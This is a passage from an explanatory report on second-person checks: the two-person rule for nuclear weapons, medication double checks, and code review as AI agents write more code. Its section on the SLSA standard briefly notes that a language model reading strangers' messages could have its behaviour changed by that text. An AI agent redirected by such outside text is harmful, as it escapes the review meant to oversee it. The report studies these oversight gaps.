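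Many people were involved, and none of them was trying to steal a weapon. But the two-person rule applies to work on nuclear weapons, and these crews believed they were handling training missiles. Because of that one mistake, none of the special guarding and handling was applied. The rule can't protect a nuclear weapon that nobody recognises as one, so identifying the weapons depends on labels, records and storage. The Minuteman safety rules, for example, separately require a reliable way to tell nuclear warheads from test and training shapes.

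The incident provides much less evidence about launch controls. The bomber's crew had no order to use the weapons and did not know they were carrying them, and the safeguards built into the warheads remained in place.

### Sagan's argument about redundancy

Three years before the flight, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan examined calls to put more guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that redundant safeguards can make a system less safe through common causes of failure, shirking and overcompensation.

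When one cause can make several safeguards fail together, multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates the danger. The outdated schedule at Minot was one such cause. Sagan worried that each added guard might be an insider working with the attackers, whose knowledge could help them defeat the other guards. The Department of Defense's rules reflect a similar tension, requiring at least two people for any operation with a nuclear weapon but telling units to use no more people than the operation needs.

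Shirking occurs when people do less because they expect others to do the job. An airman who knows that three more crews will inspect a missile has less reason to inspect it carefully himself. That would explain much of what happened at Minot, though habit and hurry would also produce a series of skipped inspections.

Overcompensation occurs when an organisation takes greater risks because it feels protected by its backups. The booster joints of the space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals, and some managers counted on the second to hold if the first failed. In January 1986 they approved a launch on a morning cold enough to stiffen both. At Minot, missiles with nuclear warheads were stored in the same bunker as similar missiles with dummy warheads. People may have accepted this because they trusted the later checks, but that is harder to establish than the shared error in the schedule.

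Sagan's article identifies ways redundancy can fail, but it does not show that a second person usually does more harm than good. The Minot incident can't show this either, because an incident report describes the checks that failed but leaves out the times similar checks caught a mistake.

### Why a key differs from a signature

A defender of the two-person rule can reply that the checks at Minot were easier to skip than a two-key launch. Missiles that a crew there failed to inspect still moved on to the next stage, and the officer's signature was accepted although he had inspected only one wing. In a launch centre, an officer who does nothing prevents the crew from sending its command.

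Locks work in the same way. The Air Force can store critical components under joint custody, as banks do with their vaults, so one person can't open the door alone. This largely prevents shirking, because the task can't go ahead without the second person's effort.

A physical barrier still can't make the second person think. Two officers who mistake a forged order for a genuine one would both turn their keys, much as Citibank's approvers all passed the Revlon payment because they shared a false belief about the software. Two officers acting together could also defeat the barrier within their own centre, which is one reason for involving other crews. But if the other crews fail to notice a lone vote, it takes effect once the timer runs out, so doing nothing lets the act proceed, as it did at Minot.

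People can also leave barriers open. In 2013 the Air Force acknowledged that launch officers had twice that year left a blast door open while a crewmate slept. One reason the rules allow an officer to sleep is that the door is secured, so both times the crew had neither the physical barrier nor a second person watching.

Where the Air Force has to rely on inspection, it can make the check more independent of the original work. Before a simulated launch test of Minuteman missiles, two people who did not prepare the test silo must do a "last-look" inspection. They physically verify that the maintenance team has disconnected and capped the ignition cable, pinned the arming devices and removed the guidance battery. If anyone enters the launch tube afterwards, a team has to repeat the inspection. The inspectors could still be careless, but they have to look at the missile itself, whereas the officer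 at Minot looked at only half of his cargo.

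## How many medication errors do pharmacists and second checkers catch?

Hospitals have a second person check medication at two points. In order verification, a pharmacist reviews the prescriber's order before anyone releases the drug. In a bedside double check, a second nurse confirms a dose that a colleague has prepared, just before the patient takes it. In tests with planted errors, second checkers have caught between 15 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the kind of error and the checkers' instructions. But researchers who watched staff give more than 5,000 doses on the wards of a children's hospital found about as many errors with a required second check as without one.

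### What a pharmacist compares

Two nurses who calculate a dose from the same prescription can both repeat the prescriber's mistake. A pharmacist has a better chance of stopping the order, because the pharmacist's job is to compare it with the patient's record and the usual use of the drug. The comparison normally covers:

- whether the dose, route and frequency suit the patient's age, weight and kidney function
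- whether the patient is allergic to the drug
- whether it interacts with the patient's other medicines or duplicates one of them
- whether it is a suitable treatment for the diagnosis

Software does part of the checking. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) compares hospitals in the United States and Finland. In both countries, the ordering system warns about duplicate medicines and about doses that may be too high for older patients or people with poor kidney function.

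The US arrangement closely resembles maker-checker. The prescriber enters an order, and a nurse can't take a routine medicine from the ward's automated dispensing cabinet until a pharmacist has verified it. The pharmacist sees the prescriber's finished order, so the check is primed, but the patient's record contains evidence from other people, such as laboratory results.

US hospitals allow staff to skip verification when a patient needs a drug urgently or when a physician is present as the patient receives it. A nurse can then override the drug cabinet, for example to get an antidote or the drugs for inserting a breathing tube. The override appears in the patient's record so that staff can match it with an order later, when verification can detect an error but no longer prevent it.

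In most of Finland, pharmacists normally verify only certain orders, such as those for high-alert medicines, which can cause serious harm if used wrongly. They do this on weekdays and after the fact, so a nurse may already have given the drug. A new electronic record system has made it possible for Helsinki University Hospital to begin verifying orders in advance.

### Counting the errors that pharmacists stop

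Cabri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors*, asked pharmacists at 11 hospitals to use the same process to document the prescribing errors they intercepted during six consecutive weeks of order verification. The researchers rated each error's potential harm on a standard index, and physicians validated the ratings. These shared methods make the hospitals easier to compare than if each had used its own definition of an error.

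A count of intercepted errors can't give a miss rate, because it leaves out the errors that pharmacists did not notice. Earlier multi-site studies that Cabri and colleagues cite found between 8.8 and 14.7 prescribing errors per 100 orders. *Pharmacists’ Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards* reports that pharmacists at a Malaysian public hospital intervened on 11,922 of 357,760 electronic prescriptions in a year, or 3.3 per cent. The lower rate may partly reflect missed errors, but the hospitals differ and their definitions may too, so the difference between the figures does not measure what the Malaysian pharmacists missed.

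In the Malaysian data, prescribers accepted 95.5 per cent of the pharmacists' interventions and did not accept the other 541. Even if all 541 were false alarms, the pharmacists would have wrongly questioned fewer than 2 in every 1,000 sound prescriptions. The true figure could be higher, because prescribers might also have accepted some mistaken suggestions.

Researchers who plant errors know the total, so they can calculate the share caught. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that advises hospitals on preventing medication errors, collected several such tests in its 2019 guidance, *Independent Double Checks*. In one, from 2001, Grasha and colleagues put artificial errors into medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and an independent check caught 95 per cent of them. Neither workload nor time on shift affected the result. In a separate part of their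 research, pharmacists randomly selected completed prescriptions awaiting collection. ISMP gives an error rate of 4.2 per cent for about 5,700 of these, which had already been through the pharmacy's normal process.

### Does a heavier workload make each check worse?

Data from a busy year at a large Houston hospital appear to contradict the finding on workload. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (Gorbach, 2013) examined 1,887,751 orders that 50 pharmacists verified between July 2011 and June 2012. The hospital's voluntary reporting system recorded 92 errors that pharmacists made during verification, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders.

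Gorbach and colleagues grouped the shifts by the average number of orders each pharmacist verified. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely* reports 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists averaged 100 to 200 orders, 8.44 at 201 to 400, and 11.11 above 400. The busiest group had more than four times as many reported errors per shift as the quietest.

Some increase is inevitable, since a pharmacist who verifies twice as many orders has twice as many chances to make a mistake. The table estimates how much of the rise comes from volume alone, assuming a typical workload for each group and similar numbers of pharmacists on duty. The workload for the top group is a guess because that group has no upper limit.

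| Orders per pharmacist per shift | Assumed typical number | Reported errors per 100 shifts | Errors expected from volume alone | Errors per order, relative to the quietest shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 150 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 1.0 |
| 201 to 400 | 300 | 8.44 | 5.16 | 1.6 |
| Over 400 | 500 | 11.11 | 8.60 | 1.3 |

On these assumptions, volume accounts for about 70 per cent of the rise. If pharmacists on the busiest shifts verified 650 orders each instead of 500, volume would account for the whole rise. The clearest sign that each order received a worse check is that reported errors more than tripled from the lowest group to the middle one, while the workload roughly doubled. But the risk per order did not rise further in the top group, and with only 92 errors across the three groups, chance could easily have affected the pattern.

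The table gives only relative risks because the published figures are inconsistent if a "shift" means one pharmacist's working day. Even a rate of 2.58 errors per 100 shifts, combined with 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders, implies at least 530 orders per shift. A shift here probably means everyone on duty. With three shifts a day, 92 errors in a year come to 8.4 per 100 shifts, which is within the reported range.

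The time available per order still matters. A pharmacist who verifies 400 orders in an eight-hour shift averages 72 seconds on each, even without breaks or other tasks. Gorbach found no statistically significant link between errors and a pharmacist's age, experience or degree. According to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs*, 31 of the 50 pharmacists made at least one reported error, so the errors were not confined to a few careless pharmacists. The researchers called for more research to find a safe maximum number of orders per hour.

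The study's most important weakness is that it counted only reported errors. If prescribers in Houston made errors at the lowest rate Cabri and colleagues cite, the year's orders would have contained about 166,000 errors. Missing only 92 of them would be a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, whereas the pharmacists in the 2001 test missed 5 per cent. It is much more likely that most misses went unnoticed or unreported. Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that verification was "remarkably safe", but the reported count alone can't support that conclusion.

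People are also more likely to report errors that are easy to recognise later. Duplicate orders for pneumococcal vaccine made up 13 per cent of the Houston reports, perhaps because a second vaccination stands out in a patient's record. A dose slightly too high for a patient's kidneys may go unnoticed. If busy staff file fewer reports, the Houston figures understate the effect of workload.

### A review and ISMP's reply

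Research on bedside double checks has a different weakness, which is that many studies did not record how the second nurse did the check. The 2012 review by Alsulami and colleagues covered 16 articles, of which only three were quantitative and only one was a randomised controlled trial in a clinical setting. In that trial, the error rate fell by a statistically significant amount.

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies that measured either the effect of double checking or how often nurses did it. Nurses completed the required check for between 52 and 97 per cent of doses. Only three studies were of good quality. One linked double checking to a significant reduction in errors, one showed no association, and one measured only whether nurses followed the rule. No study measured changes in harm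 to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that double checking reduces errors or harm.

ISMP replied within weeks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, accepting that the studies were weak but arguing that this gave hospitals no reason to abandon properly independent checks. Many of the studies were too small to detect an effect, and five relied at least partly on staff to report errors. Most covered checks on all kinds of medicine, whereas ISMP recommends checks only for selected high-alert medicines and other high-risk situations. Only three separated independent checks from primed ones. Of those, one measured only compliance, and the other two linked independent checks to fewer errors.

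ISMP also pointed out that all seven studies comparing double checking with single checking found fewer errors with double checking. That is some evidence of a benefit, but several of the differences were small enough to be chance, and poor-quality studies can share a bias that pushes their results the same way. Koyama and colleagues had reported "insufficient evidence" of a benefit, not evidence that there is none, so ISMP was partly arguing against a stronger claim than they had made.

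The two sides also read the good studies differently, with ISMP counting two that showed a benefit. One of these, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), was a simulation with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. Every pair assigned to double check noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with 54 per cent of those assigned to single check. A harder error, in a weight-based dose, was noticed by seven pairs (33 per cent) with a double check and two (9 per cent) with a single check, so that result depends on a small number of pairs. In some cases an experienced nurse talked a less experienced colleague out of a correct suspicion.

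ISMP says an independent check can detect up to 95 per cent of errors, which could cut an error rate of 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. At the 33 per cent detection rate that Douglass and colleagues found for the dosing error, a check would cut it only to 6.7 per cent.

### What nurses did when the rule required independence

ISMP's defence applies to independent checks, so its practical value depends on whether nurses check independently. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) argues for ending mandatory double checks, drawing on a study by Westbrook's team at a children's hospital in Sydney. Westbrook, a professor of health systems research at Macquarie University, was also one of the reviewers in Koyama's team.

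Trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded how any second nurse checked the dose. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check compared the observations with the patients' charts. The team counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for errors of timing. This broad definition helps explain why the team found about 70 errors per 100 doses that required a double check.

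Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses. It explained the procedure in detail and included a flow chart. The nurses nearly always involved a colleague:

- 3,296 doses (92.5 per cent) had a primed check
- 36 doses (1.0 per cent) had an independent check
- 231 doses (6.5 per cent) had an incomplete check or none

An audit that checked only whether a second nurse was present would have found more than 90 per cent compliance. But there were 72 errors per 100 doses with a complete double check and 71 without one. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the researchers found no significant association between double checking and errors or their potential severity.

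The results do not rule out a modest benefit from double checking. The adjusted odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The comparison group was small and included doses with a partial check. Nurses did only 36 independent checks, too few to test whether those work.

Each second check took the checking nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, excluding the time the other nurse spent looking for a checker. Across the hospital, that added up to about 133 hours a day, or roughly A$2.7 million a year.

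Second checks had better results when nurses could choose whether to get one. Nurses chose a second check for 416 of the 1,577 doses that did not require one. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, a statistically significant difference after adjustment. Most of the reduction was in dosing errors. Nearly all the optional checks were also primed, so a primed check can still be useful.

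One explanation is that nurses asked for help when they were unsure, which gave the second nurse a specific question to answer. Consistent with this, nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But nurses were also more likely to get an optional check when they were not multitasking, so calmer conditions may explain part of the difference. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they did not assign the checks at random.

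### Signing for a check

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes how nurses routinely tell the second checker what to expect, even when the rules require an independent check. One of the researchers, a children's pharmacist, spent 230 hours observing work at three children's units in the north of England between 2020 and 2022. Most medicines there required an independent check by two nurses, but he saw very few independent checks. One nurse described the usual version, in which a colleague shows the bottle and names the drug and the amount, and the other person "just says, yes or no".

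The units required two registered nurses to sign for a medicine. Sutherland and colleagues concluded that primed checking had developed as a way to meet this requirement, and called the process "performative at best". The nurses lacked the time and staff for the full procedure. Some also thought it was unnecessary for a familiar patient on an unchanged dose. One said of a prescription she had given on earlier shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is a reasonable guess about most repeat doses, but a nurse relying on it would miss a change in the child's weight, condition or other medicines.

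The list of medicines that only one nurse had to check did not help, because staff could not see its logic. One nurse said a salbutamol inhaler needed one check, but the same inhaler with a spacer, a plastic tube that makes it easier to use, needed two. When one hospital asked its children's service whether it wanted to drop the second signature for medicines taken by mouth, the service immediately refused. Some staff interviewed suggested that the policy served the organisation's need for control more than any concern of the people doing the work.

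One unit had barcode scanning, but it did not solve the problem. The system was meant to confirm the patient, drug and time, but it ran on laptops that staff often needed elsewhere, and many labels were unreadable. Nurses overrode it and signed by hand. Because a single researcher observed only three units, partly during the pandemic, the study can't show how common these habits are. Still, its findings of high compliance and little independence closely match the Sydney figures.

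*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and linked poor adherence to interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of an available colleague and a belief that the risk was low. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode audits improved adherence in some hospitals, but few studies tested them. Zhao and colleagues also warn that studies often treat the record of a second check as proof that a nurse did it properly.

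In a 2016 survey that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners regarded independence as an essential feature of a double check. Three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

### Testing independent checks directly

In a later randomised simulation trial, published in March 2026, Westbrook's team asked nurses to check independently and compared the results with single checking. The 82 nurses came from two children's hospitals and worked in pairs. Each pair used both methods in a two-hour session, with the order of the methods and the sets of medicines randomised. The nurses prepared 1,160 doses, which gave them 640 opportunities to detect a planted error.

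| Nurses | Errors detected with a single check | Errors detected with an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years' experience or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Independent double checks detected 11 per cent more errors overall after statistical adjustment, but the gain was significant only for experienced nurses. Some of that gain made up for weaker performance when working alone, where the less experienced nurses did better.

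A second check helped less than simple redundancy would predict. A single check missed about 34 per cent of the errors. If two such checks failed independently, both would miss only about 11 per cent, so the pair would catch 89 per cent rather than the 78 per cent they did catch.

ISMP's distinction between two types of error helps to explain this. An independent check works much better on slips that arise in one person's mind, such as miscalculations, than on errors with an outside cause, such as a confusing label or poor packaging. A second person is unlikely to make exactly the same slip, but the label or packaging can mislead everyone who sees it.

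The trial also found evidence of social loafing, a drop in effort much like the shirking Sagan described. The less experienced nurses detected 26 per cent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Westbrook reports that nurses overall were 10 per cent less likely to detect an error when working in a pair. That figure measures each nurse's own performance, so a pair could still catch more errors together than one person would.

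Telling checkers what to look for can matter even more than adding a second checker. In a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, summarised by ISMP, second nurses caught 15 per cent of wrong-patient errors with a general checklist and 80 per cent with one that specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers.

### Fewer checks, chosen by whom?

The 2026 trial supports ISMP's claim that an independent check can catch errors a single nurse would miss. But independent checks took about five extra minutes per set of medicines, and most nurses said they were not feasible on a busy ward. The simulation probably also overstates how well both methods work, since nurses who know they are in a study may look harder for errors than they would at the end of a long shift.

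Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites a US children's intensive care unit that removed mandatory checks for high-risk medicines. Konwinski and colleagues followed 4,417 children there over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. This is useful evidence from real patients, but a single unit may be too small to reveal a change in very rare, catastrophic errors. Westbrook also leads a coalition that aims to end mandatory double checks.

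ISMP agrees that hospitals check too much. It opposes double-checking every high-alert medicine or every child's medicine, and says a few well-placed checks will work better than many. It considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the right drug, dose and patient. It supports keeping independent checks for selected tasks, such as programming an infusion pump, where an error could be severe and scanning may not catch it.

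ISMP and Westbrook still disagree about who should choose which tasks get a double check. ISMP wants the hospital to choose after analysing its risks, while Westbrook would rely on the nurse's judgement at the bedside. The evidence from optional checks in Sydney supports Westbrook's approach, but a nurse who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for help, which is partly why required checks exist. In England, a 12-month feasibility study listed in ISRCTN, a public registry of clinical research, is testing whether six clinical services in three hospital trusts can cut routine double checks and support safe single checking instead. It is meant to prepare for a randomised trial that could measure the effect on errors.

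## What does code review catch, and can it keep up with code written by AI?

Code reviewers, the second readers in software teams, improve a lot of code but miss many serious flaws. In experiments where reviewers weren't told to look for security problems, between 3 and 65 per cent of them spotted one that had been planted. AI tools have since increased the amount of code waiting for review. At one company that pushed its developers to use these tools, the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

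### From pull request to merge

Programmers keep their code in a repository, a store that records every version of every file. To fix a bug, a programmer creates a branch, a separate line of work where edits affect nobody else. When the fix is ready, the programmer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to merge the branch into the main one. The pull request shows which lines would change, a description, the results of automated tests and a thread for comments.

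So far, nothing forces the programmer to wait for an answer. An administrator can change that by making the main branch a protected branch, which people can alter only under set conditions. One common condition is a required approval, which blocks the merge until someone authorized to approve it does.

GitHub, the largest service for hosting code, does not let authors approve their own pull requests. It also has a setting that cancels an approval if the author adds code afterwards. Without that setting, an author could get approval for a harmless change and then add a harmful one. Administrators can bypass these protections unless someone has turned off their ability to do so.

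SLSA, an open standard for protecting software from tampering, defines a stricter form of approval called two-party review. Two-party review was added to a draft (SLSA, 2025) and is now the highest of four levels in *Source*, the part of the standard that covers how organisations produce code. At least two "trusted persons" must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes.

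Under SLSA, an employee's change needs one other employee's approval, while an outsider's change needs two trusted reviewers. An AI agent can't be a trusted person, so its code should also need two trusted reviewers, although whether the person who set the task can be one of them is a separate question. Reviewers must approve the final version, and the system must clearly show them what merging it would do. For files that are not plain text, such as compiled programs, SLSA recommends but does not require showing reviewers a form that people can understand.

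SLSA also lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review, such as Dependabot, which updates the outside software a program relies on. The exemption requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A language model that reads messages from strangers fits poorly with the purpose of that condition, because one stranger's text might change what it does.

### What reviewers talk about

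Studies that predate AI agents found that code review did more to improve code and share knowledge than to catch serious defects. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed and interviewed Microsoft staff, surveyed developers and managers, and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. Reviewers more often suggested cleaner code or asked questions to understand the change. Review also helped teams learn from each other and keep track of colleagues' work.

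*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) combined 12 interviews and 44 survey responses with the logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google. Google had introduced review mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand. The median change was 24 lines long, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer.

The median review at Google took less than four hours. Greiler's *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* reports that small changes took about one hour and larger ones about five, while other companies reported averages of more than 15 hours. Google's reviews were this fast even though each change needs approval from someone responsible for that part of the code and from someone Google has certified in the programming language.

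### Planted flaws

Review logs show what reviewers commented on but not what they missed. Two experiments led by Larissa Braz at the University of Zurich measured what reviewers miss by asking volunteers, most of them working developers, to review about 150 lines of code with known security flaws. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), each of 146 people reviewed code with one of two flaws. One let an attacker type database commands into a text field, an attack called SQL injection. The other let a user gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative number.

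In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) put two other flaws into one change and varied the instructions. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and scrambled stored passwords with MD5, which experts no longer consider safe.

| Planted flaw | Instructions | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Review the code | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Negative number accepted | Review the code | 14 of 66 (21%) |
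| Password in the error log | Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Password in the error log | Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Unsafe scrambling method | Review the code | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Unsafe scrambling method | Look for security problems | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Telling reviewers to look for security problems helped a great deal, much as a specific prompt helped nurses catch wrong-patient errors. Also giving reviewers a security checklist did not significantly improve the results, even when it listed only items relevant to the change.

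In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told people who had missed the flaw that the code contained one, but not what it was. On a second look, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did, so the warning did not make up for a lack of knowledge.

Some reviewers also assumed that security was somebody else's job. One who missed the scrambling flaw wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." This resembles the shirking Sagan described.

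Adding another reviewer would help less than changing what each one looks for. If two people each had a 21 per cent chance of finding a flaw and worked separately, both would still miss it 62 per cent of the time. Shared gaps in knowledge would raise that figure.

These volunteers reviewed unfamiliar code for a stranger, so colleagues who know a program might do better. Every change also contained a flaw, so the experiments can't show how often reviewers would block sound code. Observational evidence is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study, covering more than 3,000 open-source projects, that credited review with reducing security bugs. They also cite an analysis of Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1 per cent of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

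### Authors who mean harm

A malicious author can choose a flaw that reviewers are unlikely to notice. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested this on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Under invented identities, they emailed its maintainers a few small patches. Each was meant to look like a minor repair but introduce a more serious fault by interacting with other code.

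The researchers reported that maintainers had accepted flawed patches, and said they themselves had stepped in before any reached the kernel. They had experimented on the maintainers without asking permission. In April 2021, after a dispute over further patches from the university, a senior maintainer stopped accepting its contributions. Volunteers rechecked hundreds of earlier ones and found most of them sound. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch in the experiment.

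These accounts conflict, and a handful of patches is too few to establish a miss rate anyway. But the method shows why a deliberate flaw can be harder to find than a careless one. A pull request or emailed patch draws attention to the changed lines, but the danger may depend on code the patch doesn't touch.

The Minnesota researchers could only propose changes, but the attacker who targeted XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, also gained the power to approve them. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years sending useful contributions to the project, which one overstretched volunteer ran. Other accounts, perhaps controlled by the same people, pressed the volunteer to share the work. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to merge changes and publish releases.

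In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let its owner run commands remotely on some computers. Much of the backdoor was disguised as test files, and an essential part of the script that activated it was only in the release package, not in the public repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower. Most Linux versions had not yet adopted the release.

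Requiring a second approval would have made the attack harder but might not have stopped it. Jia Tan would have counted as one of the two trusted people, and the other maintainer had little time. The test files were hard to read, and someone reviewing only the repository would not have seen the whole script. Catching the rest would have required a separate check that the released package matched the reviewed code.

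### A company that doubled its output

AI tools create a different problem, because honest authors can now write code faster than colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests and the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company placed no limits on spending for AI coding tools.

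The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the researchers can't be sure how much of the increase AI caused. Their more cautious estimate is about 1.5 times.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

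| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If these shares apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The half that people approved without comment is hard to interpret, because a reviewer may approve silently after reading the code carefully or without reading it at all.

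After adjusting for size, AI-authored pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review than others by the same author in the same month. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge before the increase and at least 114 hours at the peak. In 2026 that minimum was still around 73 hours. The company recovered its overall speed by sending fewer changes through this queue, and late in the study it began letting software approve some changes.

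### Why the revert rate stayed flat

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. Developers would probably have reverted more changes if less human review had let many more serious bugs through. He and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not claim that quality stayed the same.

The measure counts reverts but does not show whether AI or a person wrote the removed code. It also misses faults that developers repair with a new change, so the researchers checked whether developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging a change. Fixes followed AI-authored changes 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes, but new features also followed them 4.8 points more often. Developers who used AI seem to have been busier in general, rather than just fixing more mistakes.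 The researchers did not know which files each change touched, so they could not link a fix to a particular fault.

Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it. A password in an error log can sit there for years without breaking a test or prompting a complaint. If fewer people read the code, they may find fewer such faults, just as busy pharmacists may report fewer errors. The company's data did not cover outages, security incidents or how hard the code had become to maintain.

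Even for the faults that reverts do capture, AI reviewers and automated tests may have replaced what people used to catch, or people may rarely have caught those faults in the first place. Bacchelli and Bird's finding that few comments concerned defects makes the second explanation plausible. But written review also taught developers about each other's work, and the revert rate doesn't measure what the company lost when written review became less common.

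The merge rate is less informative. A merge means a change passed review, so a steady rate could reflect good code or approval that has become easier to get.

### Pull requests from agents in public projects

Public repositories provide a larger sample but less information about each team. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub and found that 61 per cent received no review. Of those that were reviewed, 59 per cent had only AI reviewers. People took part in reviewing 16 per cent of all the pull requests, though that total includes some that nobody merged.

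In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of the humans'. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of their comments on human work. Some of the remaining comments were brief notes such as "thanks", so not all of them count as scrutiny.

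AI-assisted code may get less human review partly because of who uses the tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and reports that a human other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

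Review rates were much lower for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Humans reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of their pull requests, or 40 per cent in repositories that stayed active throughout. Humans had reviewed only about half of this group's work in early 2024, before agents were in use, so the low rate was partly an existing habit.

Projects also seem to choose which of agents' changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Among projects that did merge unreviewed changes, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes. That makes sense if a bad test does less damage than a bad fix, although a weak test can let later faults through.

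Projects can also give less scrutiny to changes that need more. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people worked with AI, projects approved changes faster and with less scrutiny if the contributor had little prior responsibility for the code. When people worked without AI, changes from such contributors were approved more slowly and with more scrutiny. A contributor who doesn't know the code is less likely to notice an AI tool's mistake, so the reviewer matters more for that contributor's changes.

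Studies disagree about whether agents' code takes more effort to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but that four of the five agents drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took people 11.8 per cent more rounds to review. He and colleagues found slower merging and no difference in rounds. Agents in public projects may get easier tasks, which would speed up merging, whereas He and colleagues compared changes by the same author and adjusted for their size.

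Review may also be related to merging differently for humans and AI agents. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that submitter characteristics had the most influence on merging for both humans and agents. Review characteristics had contrasting effects in the two groups, so the same review record can't be interpreted the same way for both.

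AI reviewers do not appear to accept everything that other software writes. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that bot-written pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot merged at a rate 21.5 per cent lower than pull requests without a Copilot review, but the result does not show whether Copilot or the human maintainers found the problems.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

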